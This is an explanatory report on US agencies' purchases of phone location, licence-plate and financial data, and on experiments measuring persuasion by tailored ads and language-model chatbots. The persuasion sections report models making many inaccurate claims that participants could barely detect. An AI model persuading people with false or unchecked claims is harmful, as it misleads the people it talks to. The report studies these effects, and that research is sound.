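Contracts are the most precise evidence of who bought location data. The contracts EFF collected are mostly from 2018 to 2021, and they show how much agencies paid but little about how the agencies used the data.

| Buyer | Product | Reported price | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security research agency | Five licenses for Venntel's website | $100,000 | Analysis project covering Central America and Mexico |
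| The same agency, months later | A year of Venntel's regional data, delivered daily | over $650,000 | The same project |
| FBI | One license for Venntel's website | $22,000 | Unknown, as the contract is heavily redacted |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | One-year Venntel license | $25,000 | Canceled within a month |
| Iowa Air National Guard | One-year Locate X license | $35,000 | "Federal mission requirements overseas" |
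| US special operations command for Africa | Anomaly 6 data feed | $589,000 | Evaluation, later ended |

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the Department of Homeland Security for records about purchases of location data by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and other agencies, and published them in 2022. They included more than 113,000 location points from three days in 2018, or about 26 a minute, apparently all from one area in the Southwest. The data shows that CBP received records in bulk, rather than only those from phones of people it already suspected. The total isn't enough to work out how many people CBP was watching, because one phone can produce hundreds of points.

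In March 2026, 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* described an internal Homeland Security document confirming for the first time that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used location data from the advertising industry. The purchases may be several years old. AI Analytics' *SpyLedger procurement and oversight* (2026), a database of public records on such purchases, summarizes a 2024 privacy assessment in which CBP described an evaluation of location data that lasted from December 2018 to September 2023. CBP said it had stopped collecting new data from vendors but was still using what it had kept.

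Also in September 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general reported that CBP, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had failed to follow privacy policies when buying and using this data. Oversight seems to have had some effect, since CBP said it would need a new privacy assessment before it resumed collection. But three years later, an official tracker still listed the inspector general's recommendation for a department-wide policy as open.

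In January 2026, ICE asked companies for information about "commercial Big Data and Ad Tech" that its investigators could use. According to Project Salt Box, the agency wanted software that could find every phone in an area such as a city block and trace each one to a home and workplace. A request for information doesn't commit an agency to buying anything, and it can include features that no company can supply. The request is therefore good evidence that ICE wanted this capability, but it doesn't show that ICE had it.

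NPR reported that ICE was also increasing its surveillance of protesters and people who film its agents, using facial recognition, license plate data and demands to technology companies for user information. It did not report that ICE had used purchased phone locations to find protesters. Such a finding would be much stronger evidence of political use than a contract or a request.

### The FBI director's answer

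Officials choose their words carefully under oath, so their testimony is useful evidence but hard to interpret. In March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the bureau "uses all tools" and that "we do purchase commercially available information", which he said had produced valuable intelligence. Wyden took this as an admission. But an FBI spokesperson told FedScoop, "The Director did not state the FBI is purchasing Americans' location data" (*Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI*).

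The spokesperson was right about Patel's words, since Patel had not mentioned location, but he had also declined to rule it out. His predecessor, Christopher Wray, testified in 2023 that the FBI had bought location data derived from internet advertising for a national security pilot project, but that the project was no longer active and the bureau was not then buying such data.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, also reported in November 2025 that the FBI does not buy continuous or real-time location data from any phone, internet or electronic service provider, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data*. That finding does not cover historical records, such as a list of everywhere a phone went last month, or purchases from data brokers. The board's finding, Patel's testimony and the spokesperson's correction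 could all be true whether or not the FBI buys historical location records from brokers.

Intelligence Online's *FBI increasingly relying on Clearview AI, Babel Street, and ZeroFox* (2025) reports that the bureau's use of Babel Street is growing. But Babel Street's best-known product searches social media, so even a large contract wouldn't show that the FBI uses Locate X, the company's phone-location tool.

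### What the intelligence agencies have disclosed

The most candid official account is a review of government purchases of commercially available information, which a panel of outside advisers wrote for the director of national intelligence (ODNI, 2022). The director's office kept the review secret until June 2023, when it released a partly declassified version in response to a request from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

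The panel concluded that commercially available information now includes sensitive details about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person, if at all. An August 2026 letter from EPIC quotes Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, as saying that if the agency had collected such information by traditional methods, "it would be top secret sensitive". The panel also warned that phone records could be used to identify everyone who attended a protest or rally.

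EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) highlights another finding, that the intelligence agencies did not know how much of this data they were collecting, what types they had or what they were doing with it. The panel's first recommendation was therefore to catalog the data. It advised against relying on contracts alone because earlier attempts to reconstruct purchases from procurement records had failed. Journalists working from public contracts are likely to miss many purchases, since even officials with access to secret contracts couldn't produce a full list that way.

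Two agencies have disclosed data purchases in letters or memos to Congress. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said in January 2021 that it was paying another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. It kept American locations in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the DIA's lawyers, oversight office and senior leaders. Staff had received approval five times in two and a half years. When asked in March 2026 whether the DIA was still buying Americans' location data, its director said only that its purchases followed the law. The NSA confirmed in December 2023 that it bought internet metadata, which can show which computers exchanged data but not what people wrote. The purchases included records of communications entirely within the United States.

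Intelligence agencies' current policy requires a public report every two years, according to AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026), and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes the report as short but says it includes new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, as well as some of their spending and uses of the data.

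Sherman argues that the report widened a gap between the intelligence agencies and the rest of the government, and that Congress should require federal law enforcement to disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data. The gap matters because agencies such as ICE and CBP can detain people but are not part of the intelligence community, so its reporting rules do not apply to them. FedScoop found that law enforcement agencies had not published rules comparable to the intelligence agencies' framework. The FBI did not directly answer FedScoop's questions about whether anyone audits its purchases for misuse.

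ODNI wants to build a single online marketplace where agencies can buy commercial data, according to contract documents described in PogoWasRight's *Hell No*. Critics object that this would encourage more purchases. Because every order would go through one system, the marketplace could also produce the catalog that the 2022 panel wanted, but the public would benefit only if ODNI published the totals.

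### The case for buying

Supporters argue that agencies should not have to ignore data that anyone else can buy. At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he hoped the FBI would use such data "if any other person can buy it" and it helps the bureau find "a depraved child molester or savage cartel leader". He compared the data to trash left at the curb, which police may search because the owner no longer has a privacy interest in it.

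Some uses of this data have reportedly succeeded. The Secret Service used Locate X in 2018 to seize illegal card readers that thieves had attached to gas pumps. ICE used location data to help identify immigrants whom it later arrested, and government documents mention using the data to find tunnels under the border. Although the 2022 panel was critical, it had no doubt that commercial data was valuable for intelligence. According to CBS News, it also warned that the agencies would be at a disadvantage against their adversaries if they lost access to certain datasets.

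These examples show that the data can help, but not how often. Nobody has published both how many searches led to an arrest and how many led nowhere. The IRS and the Drug Enforcement Administration gave up on Venntel. It is also unclear how many of the successful investigations could have used a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need one to get a person's past locations from a phone company. A warrant would work for a known suspect, but it is harder to see how agents could have used one to find a tunnel nobody knew about.

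Critics reject Cotton's comparison with trash. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology said a better one would be paying a landlord for the key to someone's apartment. People know when they put a bag on the curb, but many have no idea that a weather app is selling their movements. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the buyer matters too, because a car rental company "can't send armed federal agents to bust down your door".

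Barring American agencies from buying personal data would not stop foreign governments from buying it. European intelligence agencies already buy advertising data, and interface's *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* warns that foreign adversaries can get the same datasets. A hostile government could use such data to look for phones that visit the CIA. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict what companies collect or sell.

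### Searches that leave no public record

A contract states the price of access but not how often the data was used. An FBI agent with a $22,000 license, for example, could have used it every day or never. Venntel could presumably count searches on its own website, but when it delivered a whole region's data to a government server each day, only the agency could know how often its staff searched the files.

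The DIA's five approvals are a rare exception, but they do not show how many people were affected. One approved search could have covered a single phone or every phone in a neighborhood. ODNI (2026) publishes annual statistics on intelligence agencies' use of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other national security powers, but no comparable annual count exists for law enforcement searches of purchased data.

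Contracts also don't always show what an agency bought. An ICE order from Penlink worth about $2.3 million, signed in September 2025, lists two products but not Webloc, the phone-tracking program that 404 Media reported ICE had acquired from the company that year. Sometimes the agency's name doesn't appear on the contract. The DIA paid another agency to buy data for it, and the broker Near Intelligence sold data to contractors who passed it on to military and intelligence agencies, as Ankney recounts in *Data Mining*.

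Babel Street's terms banned customers from using Locate X data as evidence or even mentioning it in legal proceedings. An agent could use the data to find a suspect and then build the case from other sources, and the defendant's lawyer would have no reason to ask about the data or challenge its use. By March 2026, according to NPR, courts had not ruled on federal agencies' bulk purchases from data brokers.

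Political pressure has sometimes curbed these purchases where courts have not. In June 2026, lawmakers announced that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives would end its Webloc contract and review whether its other suppliers used advertising data. That may stop future searches, but to learn whom the bureau had already looked for, an outside investigator would need search logs showing each user's name, the phone or area searched and the reason given. For European intelligence agencies, interface recommends that oversight bodies review such logs regularly and ask for more detail when they need it.

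## Studies of targeted persuasion and of self-censorship

An official who had bought phone records covering Nora Vance's tenants' association could identify its members and use the advertising IDs in the records to send them tailored messages. The members might also go quiet simply because they suspected that someone was watching. Researchers have studied how well such messages persuade people and how strong this chilling effect is.

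### Personality ads and Cambridge Analytica

The best-known field evidence for psychological targeting comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three Facebook advertising campaigns for ordinary products. In the largest, for a British beauty retailer, they wrote some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, then used Facebook "likes" to find women of each type. Liking "Stargate", for example, suggested introversion. Women who saw an ad that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one.

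That campaign reached 3.1 million people and produced only 390 purchases. Matched ads led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people and mismatched ads to about 10, a difference of 0.005 percentage points. The comparison also favors targeting, because a mismatched ad might put people off. Only the third campaign, for a puzzle game, compared a tailored ad with the company's standard one. The game was installed by 0.37 percent of people after the tailored ad and 0.32 percent after the standard ad.

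Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious for using Facebook data to target American voters in 2016. Britain's information regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. It concluded that the company had bought commercial data, by one estimate over 130 billion data points, mostly about millions of US voters, and combined it with information that an academic had taken from Facebook. But the company built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and its staff worried about some of their leaders' public claims of influence. The regulator found no evidence that the company had worked on Britain's EU referendum beyond some early inquiries.

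The ICO investigated how the company handled data and did not examine whether its ads changed votes. Several senior figures declined to be interviewed. At a later UK parliamentary hearing, an MP suggested that newly published evidence might undermine the regulator's conclusions. The investigation is good evidence that a private firm could assemble files on millions of voters, but weak evidence about whether those files helped it persuade anyone.

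### Tailored messages against one good message

Randomized experiments test persuasion more directly. In a 2023 study led by Ben Tappin, more than 23,000 people watched video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, and the researchers learned which ads worked on whom. Over 5,000 people then took part in a second phase. Some saw a random ad, others the ad that had worked best overall, and others an ad that a machine-learning model had picked for people like them. A control group received only basic information. The MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that choosing an ad by a single trait, such as party affiliation, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best ad.

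Adding a second, third or fourth trait did not increase the benefit. The benefit also varied between the two issues and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Many American states record voters' party registration, so a campaign could get much of this benefit without buying data from a broker.

A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a stock of ads. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant and had it write short messages on four policy issues. Messages tailored to people's real traits raised support by an average of 4.83 percentage points compared with a control group. Messages tailored to false traits raised it by 3.12 points, and generic messages by 6.20. The difference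 between generic messages and those tailored to real traits was not statistically significant, and using nine traits worked no better than using one.

In this experiment, correctly tailored messages had about 1.5 times the effect of wrongly tailored ones. The ratio was similar in the beauty campaign, but here the difference could have been due to chance. Generic messages had the largest effect of the three, but a study that left them out might have suggested that tailoring worked.

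The result doesn't rule out that better tailoring could work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with critics that other methods might succeed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalization as conflicting and cites an argument that personalization needs richer information, such as personality or moral values. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads were more persuasive when matched to personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove this advantage. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly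 more persuasive than a generic one.

### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot can use facts about a person and also respond to their objections. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. Their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher when they debated GPT-4 with personal data than when they debated a human without it.

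However, that comparison changes two things at once, replacing a person with a model and giving the model personal data. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds were 49 percent higher than when it did not (95 percent confidence interval from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher). The original paper called this difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and withdrew the claim. Salvi and colleagues no longer say that this comparison establishes a benefit from personalization. The experiment also measured opinions only right after the debate.

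A much larger study measured the effect of personalization more precisely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it. Others had been trained to use those together with nine demographic and political facts. Personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group, so personalization added little to the models' persuasiveness.

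Other changes mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence in its arguments added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. But when the newer version was told to provide information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

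These results suggest that personal data matters less to persuasion than control of a capable model. But small organizations could benefit too. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 and made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

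### Experts, petitions and fading effects

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 people, that compared newer models with human experts. Elite debaters, who had chosen their topics and been paid to prepare, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI beat them by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. They attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it could make, and participants could barely tell which claims were false.

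The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. If one voter in a hundred had the conversation with AI, average opinion nationwide would move by only about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points months later.

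Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults who could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed the most opinions differed from those that won the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

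Because of this mismatch, the small benefit of personalization in studies of opinions may not carry over to behavior. The increase in signing also came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so personal data could matter more for deciding whom to contact than for deciding what to say. A campaign could use a broker's file to find supporters who hadn't yet acted, then send them all the same message. An official who wanted to discredit Nora would need the file to find the other eleven members of her group, but not necessarily to write to each of them differently. These experiments couldn't test that use of data because the researchers recruited participants from survey panels and assigned them a cause at random.

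### What survey experiments miss

Participants in these studies agreed to take part and were paid, and few people may want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot outside a survey. But someone who uses the same assistant every day could receive far more persuasion than any participant did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies test a single, simplified encounter, such as rating one message. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effect, or people might tire of them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of AI advice on personal matters, cites earlier work in which personalization made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. That kind of trust could make later persuasion easier, though an experiment on a single political issue would not detect this effect.

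Experiments with one chatbot also don't show what would happen if its owner decided which arguments millions of people could hear. According to the study of expert persuaders, a company could gain influence this way even if every campaign had equal access to its models. A social-media platform could do something similar by changing which posts people see. Cheap persuasion could help charities and activists compete with richer opponents, but only if the company let its models argue for them.

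Most persuasion experiments don't measure messages meant to keep people from acting. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, studied such messages in the 2016 US election. About 13,500 people used software that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the vote, and the researchers matched participants to official voting records. They searched the Facebook ads for calls to boycott the election, false information about how to vote, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side.

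Turnout was 65.89 percent among people who had seen at least one of these ads and 67.75 percent among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. To make the groups comparable, Kim and colleagues gave more weight to unexposed people who resembled the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including past voting. The gap was about 17 points among non-white voters in battleground counties where minorities were the majority, although estimates for some small subgroups were imprecise.

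The study was observational, and advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote for reasons the data didn't capture. The turnout gap was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen no political ads. Their estimate of 4.7 million lost votes nationally also looks too high. It equals 1.86 percent of about 250 million people, roughly the whole adult population, so it seems to assume that every adult saw one of the ads. Still, the study is better evidence about deterring voters than an experiment on policy opinions, because it measured whether people voted.

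### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

Surveillance could weaken opposition without changing anyone's mind if it made people afraid to speak or read. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, which showed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism, which are legal to read. Penney tracked monthly views of articles on 48 topics from a US government list, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Views fell by nearly 30 percent after the disclosures.

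Other events could have caused some of the fall. During a war, for example, people read articles about the groups fighting in it, and they may stop when the war leaves the news. Penney looked for a sudden drop in June 2013 and a change in the trend afterward, and found both. He also used a survey to identify the topics people considered most sensitive. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where he was a fellow, reports that views of articles on those topics fell even further. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia would not explain that pattern, though a faster decline in news about the most sensitive topics might.

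Page views cannot show who stopped reading or whether they found the same information elsewhere. The study also measured a response to publicity about surveillance, whereas a secret program could identify members of an opposition group without frightening anyone into silence. And people who avoid an article about terrorism harm a political movement much less than people who leave a meeting or refuse to sign a petition.

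An experiment can rule out the effect of news events by reminding only some participants that they may be watched. In a study published in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff gave a randomly chosen group such a reminder, then showed all participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State. Reminded participants who thought surveillance was justified were less willing to speak up if they believed most others disagreed with them. However, participants only said what they would do, and they faced no real risk from posting.

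In a 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN America, about one in six American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Worried writers may have been more likely to answer, and the survey could not measure what respondents would have done without surveillance. It also predates language models that can cheaply read everyone's posts.

The US government's review of visa holders' social-media posts would allow a more current test. Researchers could compare how often foreign and American students at the same universities posted about politics before and after the review became public. Both groups would see the same news, but only the foreign students could lose their visas, so a larger fall in their political posts would suggest that fear of monitoring was the cause. Researchers would have to recruit the students and collect their earlier posts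 before any were deleted. The students with the most to fear might also refuse to take part.

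## Combined surveillance systems in the United States

Foreign students in the United States have reason to worry about more than their posts, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also uses records of people's driving, financial transactions and phone locations. Its Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already have systems that combine several of these kinds of records. The public evidence about these systems comes mainly from court files, contracts, police search logs and former officials.

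### From a license plate to a traffic stop

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) is an Associated Press investigation of a program that watches millions of American drivers. Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials, who spoke anonymously, and reviewed thousands of pages of court and government documents.

Roadside cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each license plate and stores it with the location. After many scans, the records show where a car usually goes, which Border Patrol calls its "pattern of life". An algorithm flags cars whose starting point, destination or route looks abnormal, and a person then examines the record. A short trip to the border region or a route that avoids official checkpoints can be enough to arouse suspicion. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines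 a short trip or an abnormal route. One former official compared the system to a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents used to develop about smugglers.

Agents may then alert local police, who look for a traffic violation that would justify a stop. Officers call this a "whisper" or "wall" stop because it walls off the real reason from the driver. Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy, testified, "There's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for."

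Babb was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Alek Schott, a Houston man he had stopped in 2022. Federal agents knew that Schott had spent a night at a hotel about 80 miles from the border and met a female colleague there in the morning. The two had then driven to a business meeting. Deputies held Schott at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Babb had deleted his group chat with federal agents, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. The case was still pending in November 2025.

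In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo drove for a company that carries packages from immigrants to their families in Mexico. Police and court records show that Border Patrol had requested the stop. The search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually gave up trying to seize the cash and the truck. By then, the company's owner had spent an estimated $20,000 on lawyers.

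Court records are strong evidence that Border Patrol's tips led to these two stops, but they don't show how often such tips are right. A former agent in California said that 85 percent of his searches found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These claims could all be true, because the agent may have been unusually good at choosing cars, and Babb may have meant all his searches rather than only those that followed a tip. Without counts of tips, searches and seizures, nobody outside the agency can calculate the program's precision.

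Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and constitutional protections govern their use. At least one safeguard seems to have lapsed. DHS said in a 2017 policy document that agents would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended, but in October 2025 an AP photographer visited more than two dozen Arizona sites where Border Patrol had sought camera permits and found most of the equipment still there. Former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its covert readers in court.

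The network also extends beyond the border. One camera near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico, and Border Patrol can use license-plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration and local police. A federal program called Operation Stonegarden helps local forces buy readers and pays their officers overtime for border work. It gave out $342 million over four years, and Congress has allocated $450 million for the next four. Texas deputies and federal agents shared drivers' home addresses and social-media profiles in their group chat after stops, so a plate scan could lead to officers sharing much more information about a driver.

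### Financial records and the Olson stop

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol also has units, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, that analyze people's financial activity. The units became publicly known because prosecutors had to give Kyle Olson, a defendant in Montana, a DHS document explaining why police had stopped him.

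In May 2026, Olson was driving home to Wisconsin through Montana from a job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, a Border Patrol analyst had reviewed his criminal history and found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The analyst told the Montana Highway Patrol, and a sergeant stopped Olson, citing an obstructed license plate. Officers found marijuana products in the car, and Olson faced charges of driving under the influence and possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. The day after the story broke, Uncovered Investigates (2026) noted in *The Highway Tip Sheet* that the available records did not show how the case had ended.

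The link between the analysis and the stop is unusually well documented because the analyst and the sergeant both described it in writing, but the source of the financial data is unclear. CBP would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants, and EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* reported in October that the agency had still refused to explain how it acquired the records. Joseph Cox, who wrote the 404 Media story, thought a warrant was unlikely because the people targeted are not suspected of a specific crime. His inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Border Patrol bought the data, since banks have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and law enforcement agencies can search those reports.

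In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an NPR interviewer raised the defense that the program worked. Cox called this fair but pointed to an earlier Texas case in which police searched an innocent driver's car. The Olson stop is also weak evidence that financial analysis finds drug traffickers. Olson already had a criminal record, which may have mattered more than his finances, and nobody has published how many other drivers the teams flagged.

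404 Media identified teams in two of Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane on the Canadian border and Laredo on the Mexican border. CBP declined to say whether there were others. In a statement quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the agency said it uses "intelligence-informed analysis" to allocate resources and help identify threats, and that it follows the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements. It added that disclosing its methods could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public.

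Officers who cite a license plate to hide a secret source are using what lawyers call parallel construction. Documents in Olson's case exposed the original source, but a driver whom officers search and release has no criminal case, so there are no such documents to request.

### Tangles and Webloc

ICE can search social media and phone locations with two products from the company Penlink. *Uncovering Webloc* (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, is the most thorough study of them. It draws on contracts, leaked manuals, sales documents and 96 freedom-of-information requests to European authorities.

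Tangles searches social media, web forums and other online sources for a name, phone number, email address or username. Analysts can use it to see what someone posts, whom they interact with and which events they attend, or to find groups of people with friends or workplaces in common. Webloc, sold as an add-on, searches phone locations from apps and advertising, much as Locate X does. It can also identify phones that were in two or more places within a set period.

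A 2021 sales proposal to police in El Salvador described data from 500 million devices, updated every 4 to 24 hours, and suggested sending "ground forces" to places a suspect visits. Christl and colleagues could not check how many phones Webloc covers now or how accurate it is. Both products' capabilities are well documented, but it is an inference that ICE analysts use them together, for instance by finding a phone at a protest in Webloc and then searching Tangles for its owner.

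Contracts show that ICE paid $225,060 for Tangles in 2022–23, very probably including Webloc, and $3.4 million for Cobwebs and Tangles licenses between 2023 and 2025. Cobwebs, the Israeli company that developed Tangles and Webloc, merged with Penlink in 2023. ICE said it had stopped using purchased phone locations in late 2023. ICE's September 2025 order, worth up to $2.3 million, doesn't mention Webloc, but Christl and colleagues cite a related public document that does. According to that document, ICE's investigators use the system for "domestic and international investigations into cross-border crimes".

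Penlink says its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children, combat trafficking and identify possible terrorist threats. It told the Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only locations tied to device identifiers, with no data on age, gender or interests. *Webloc, Penlink's ad-based location surveillance system, and its customers in more countries* (2026) reports that Penlink also says its suppliers get users' consent. Christl and colleagues could not verify the claims about consent or about what Webloc contains. A 2025 Penlink document describes Webloc as generating "demographic insights".

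There is better evidence of how local police use these tools. Tucson's police bought Tangles and Webloc for sex-trafficking investigations, with money from a state border-security fund. An internal report describes how they used the tools to investigate a series of burglaries and thefts, including of cigarettes worth thousands of dollars. Webloc showed phones that were near the crimes and kept returning to the same apartment. The report is evidence that purchased data can help solve ordinary crimes, but it also shows that police used a system bought to fight trafficking to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates.

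Use of Penlink's system varies widely. Los Angeles police made 136 queries in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, while an analyst at the sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, had used it only a few times.

In Flatwater Free Press' *This Nebraska company is supplying ICE with surveillance tech*, Nebraska sheriff Aaron Hanson defended police use of Penlink's tools on the same grounds as Senator Tom Cotton, but said police should get a warrant for data that isn't available to everyone.

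The tools' targets depend on who is using them. In 2020, a Cobwebs training manual used Black Lives Matter activists and a journalist as examples of people to monitor. Two years later, when a different party held the White House, another manual explained how to target people who had taken part in the January 6 protests.

### A million people under watch

Neither Penlink product scores people's risk. ICE has asked Thomson Reuters to supply the American system that comes closest to combining prediction, purchased data and social-media monitoring. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported the award in September. The agreement is worth up to $125 million over five years.

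According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems*, ICE's original plan described continuous monitoring of up to a million people or organizations, with automatic alerts and risk scores. The system would combine arrest and court records with phone locations, license plate scans and social-media information. Monitoring a million targets for five years with the full $125 million would cost $25 per target per year. This is only a rough estimate, because the agreement also covers other work and ICE may monitor far fewer targets.

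The plan is good evidence of what ICE wanted but weaker evidence of what it will get, because the agency changed how it bought the system and has not made clear whether it also changed the requirements. ICE had intended to give Thomson Reuters the work without competition, but abandoned that approach in August 2026 after what it called "industry feedback". Thomson Reuters then submitted the only bid. ICE says the system is for screening and vetting people, developing leads and analyzing crime.

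Penlink may soon supply a larger platform too. In October 2026, DHS announced that it planned to give the company a no-bid contract for software that at least 500 agents could use at once, according to *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026). The platform would hold billions of communication records, including live wiretaps, emails, financial records and social-media data. It would also hold "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a cell tower during a given period. Agents could ask an AI assistant questions in plain English, and it would summarize, map, translate and transcribe the records.

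ICE wants the system to log every use of the assistant, and it forbids using its data to train outside AI models. The logs would help an auditor find misuse if someone outside the investigation reads them. Investigators need a court order for wiretaps, but not for the locations in Webloc. The notice does not specify whether Webloc's data would feed the new platform. If it did, agents could search wiretap records and Webloc locations together.

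### Palantir and the linking of federal databases

Government agencies also hold a lot of personal information that they collected for other reasons. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), a policy brief by a University of Michigan graduate student, describes how DHS has paid the data-analysis company Palantir to assemble this information. The brief reports more than $113 million in total federal funding but doesn't break this down by system. Palantir's software creates a "dashboard" on each person from sources such as tax records and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

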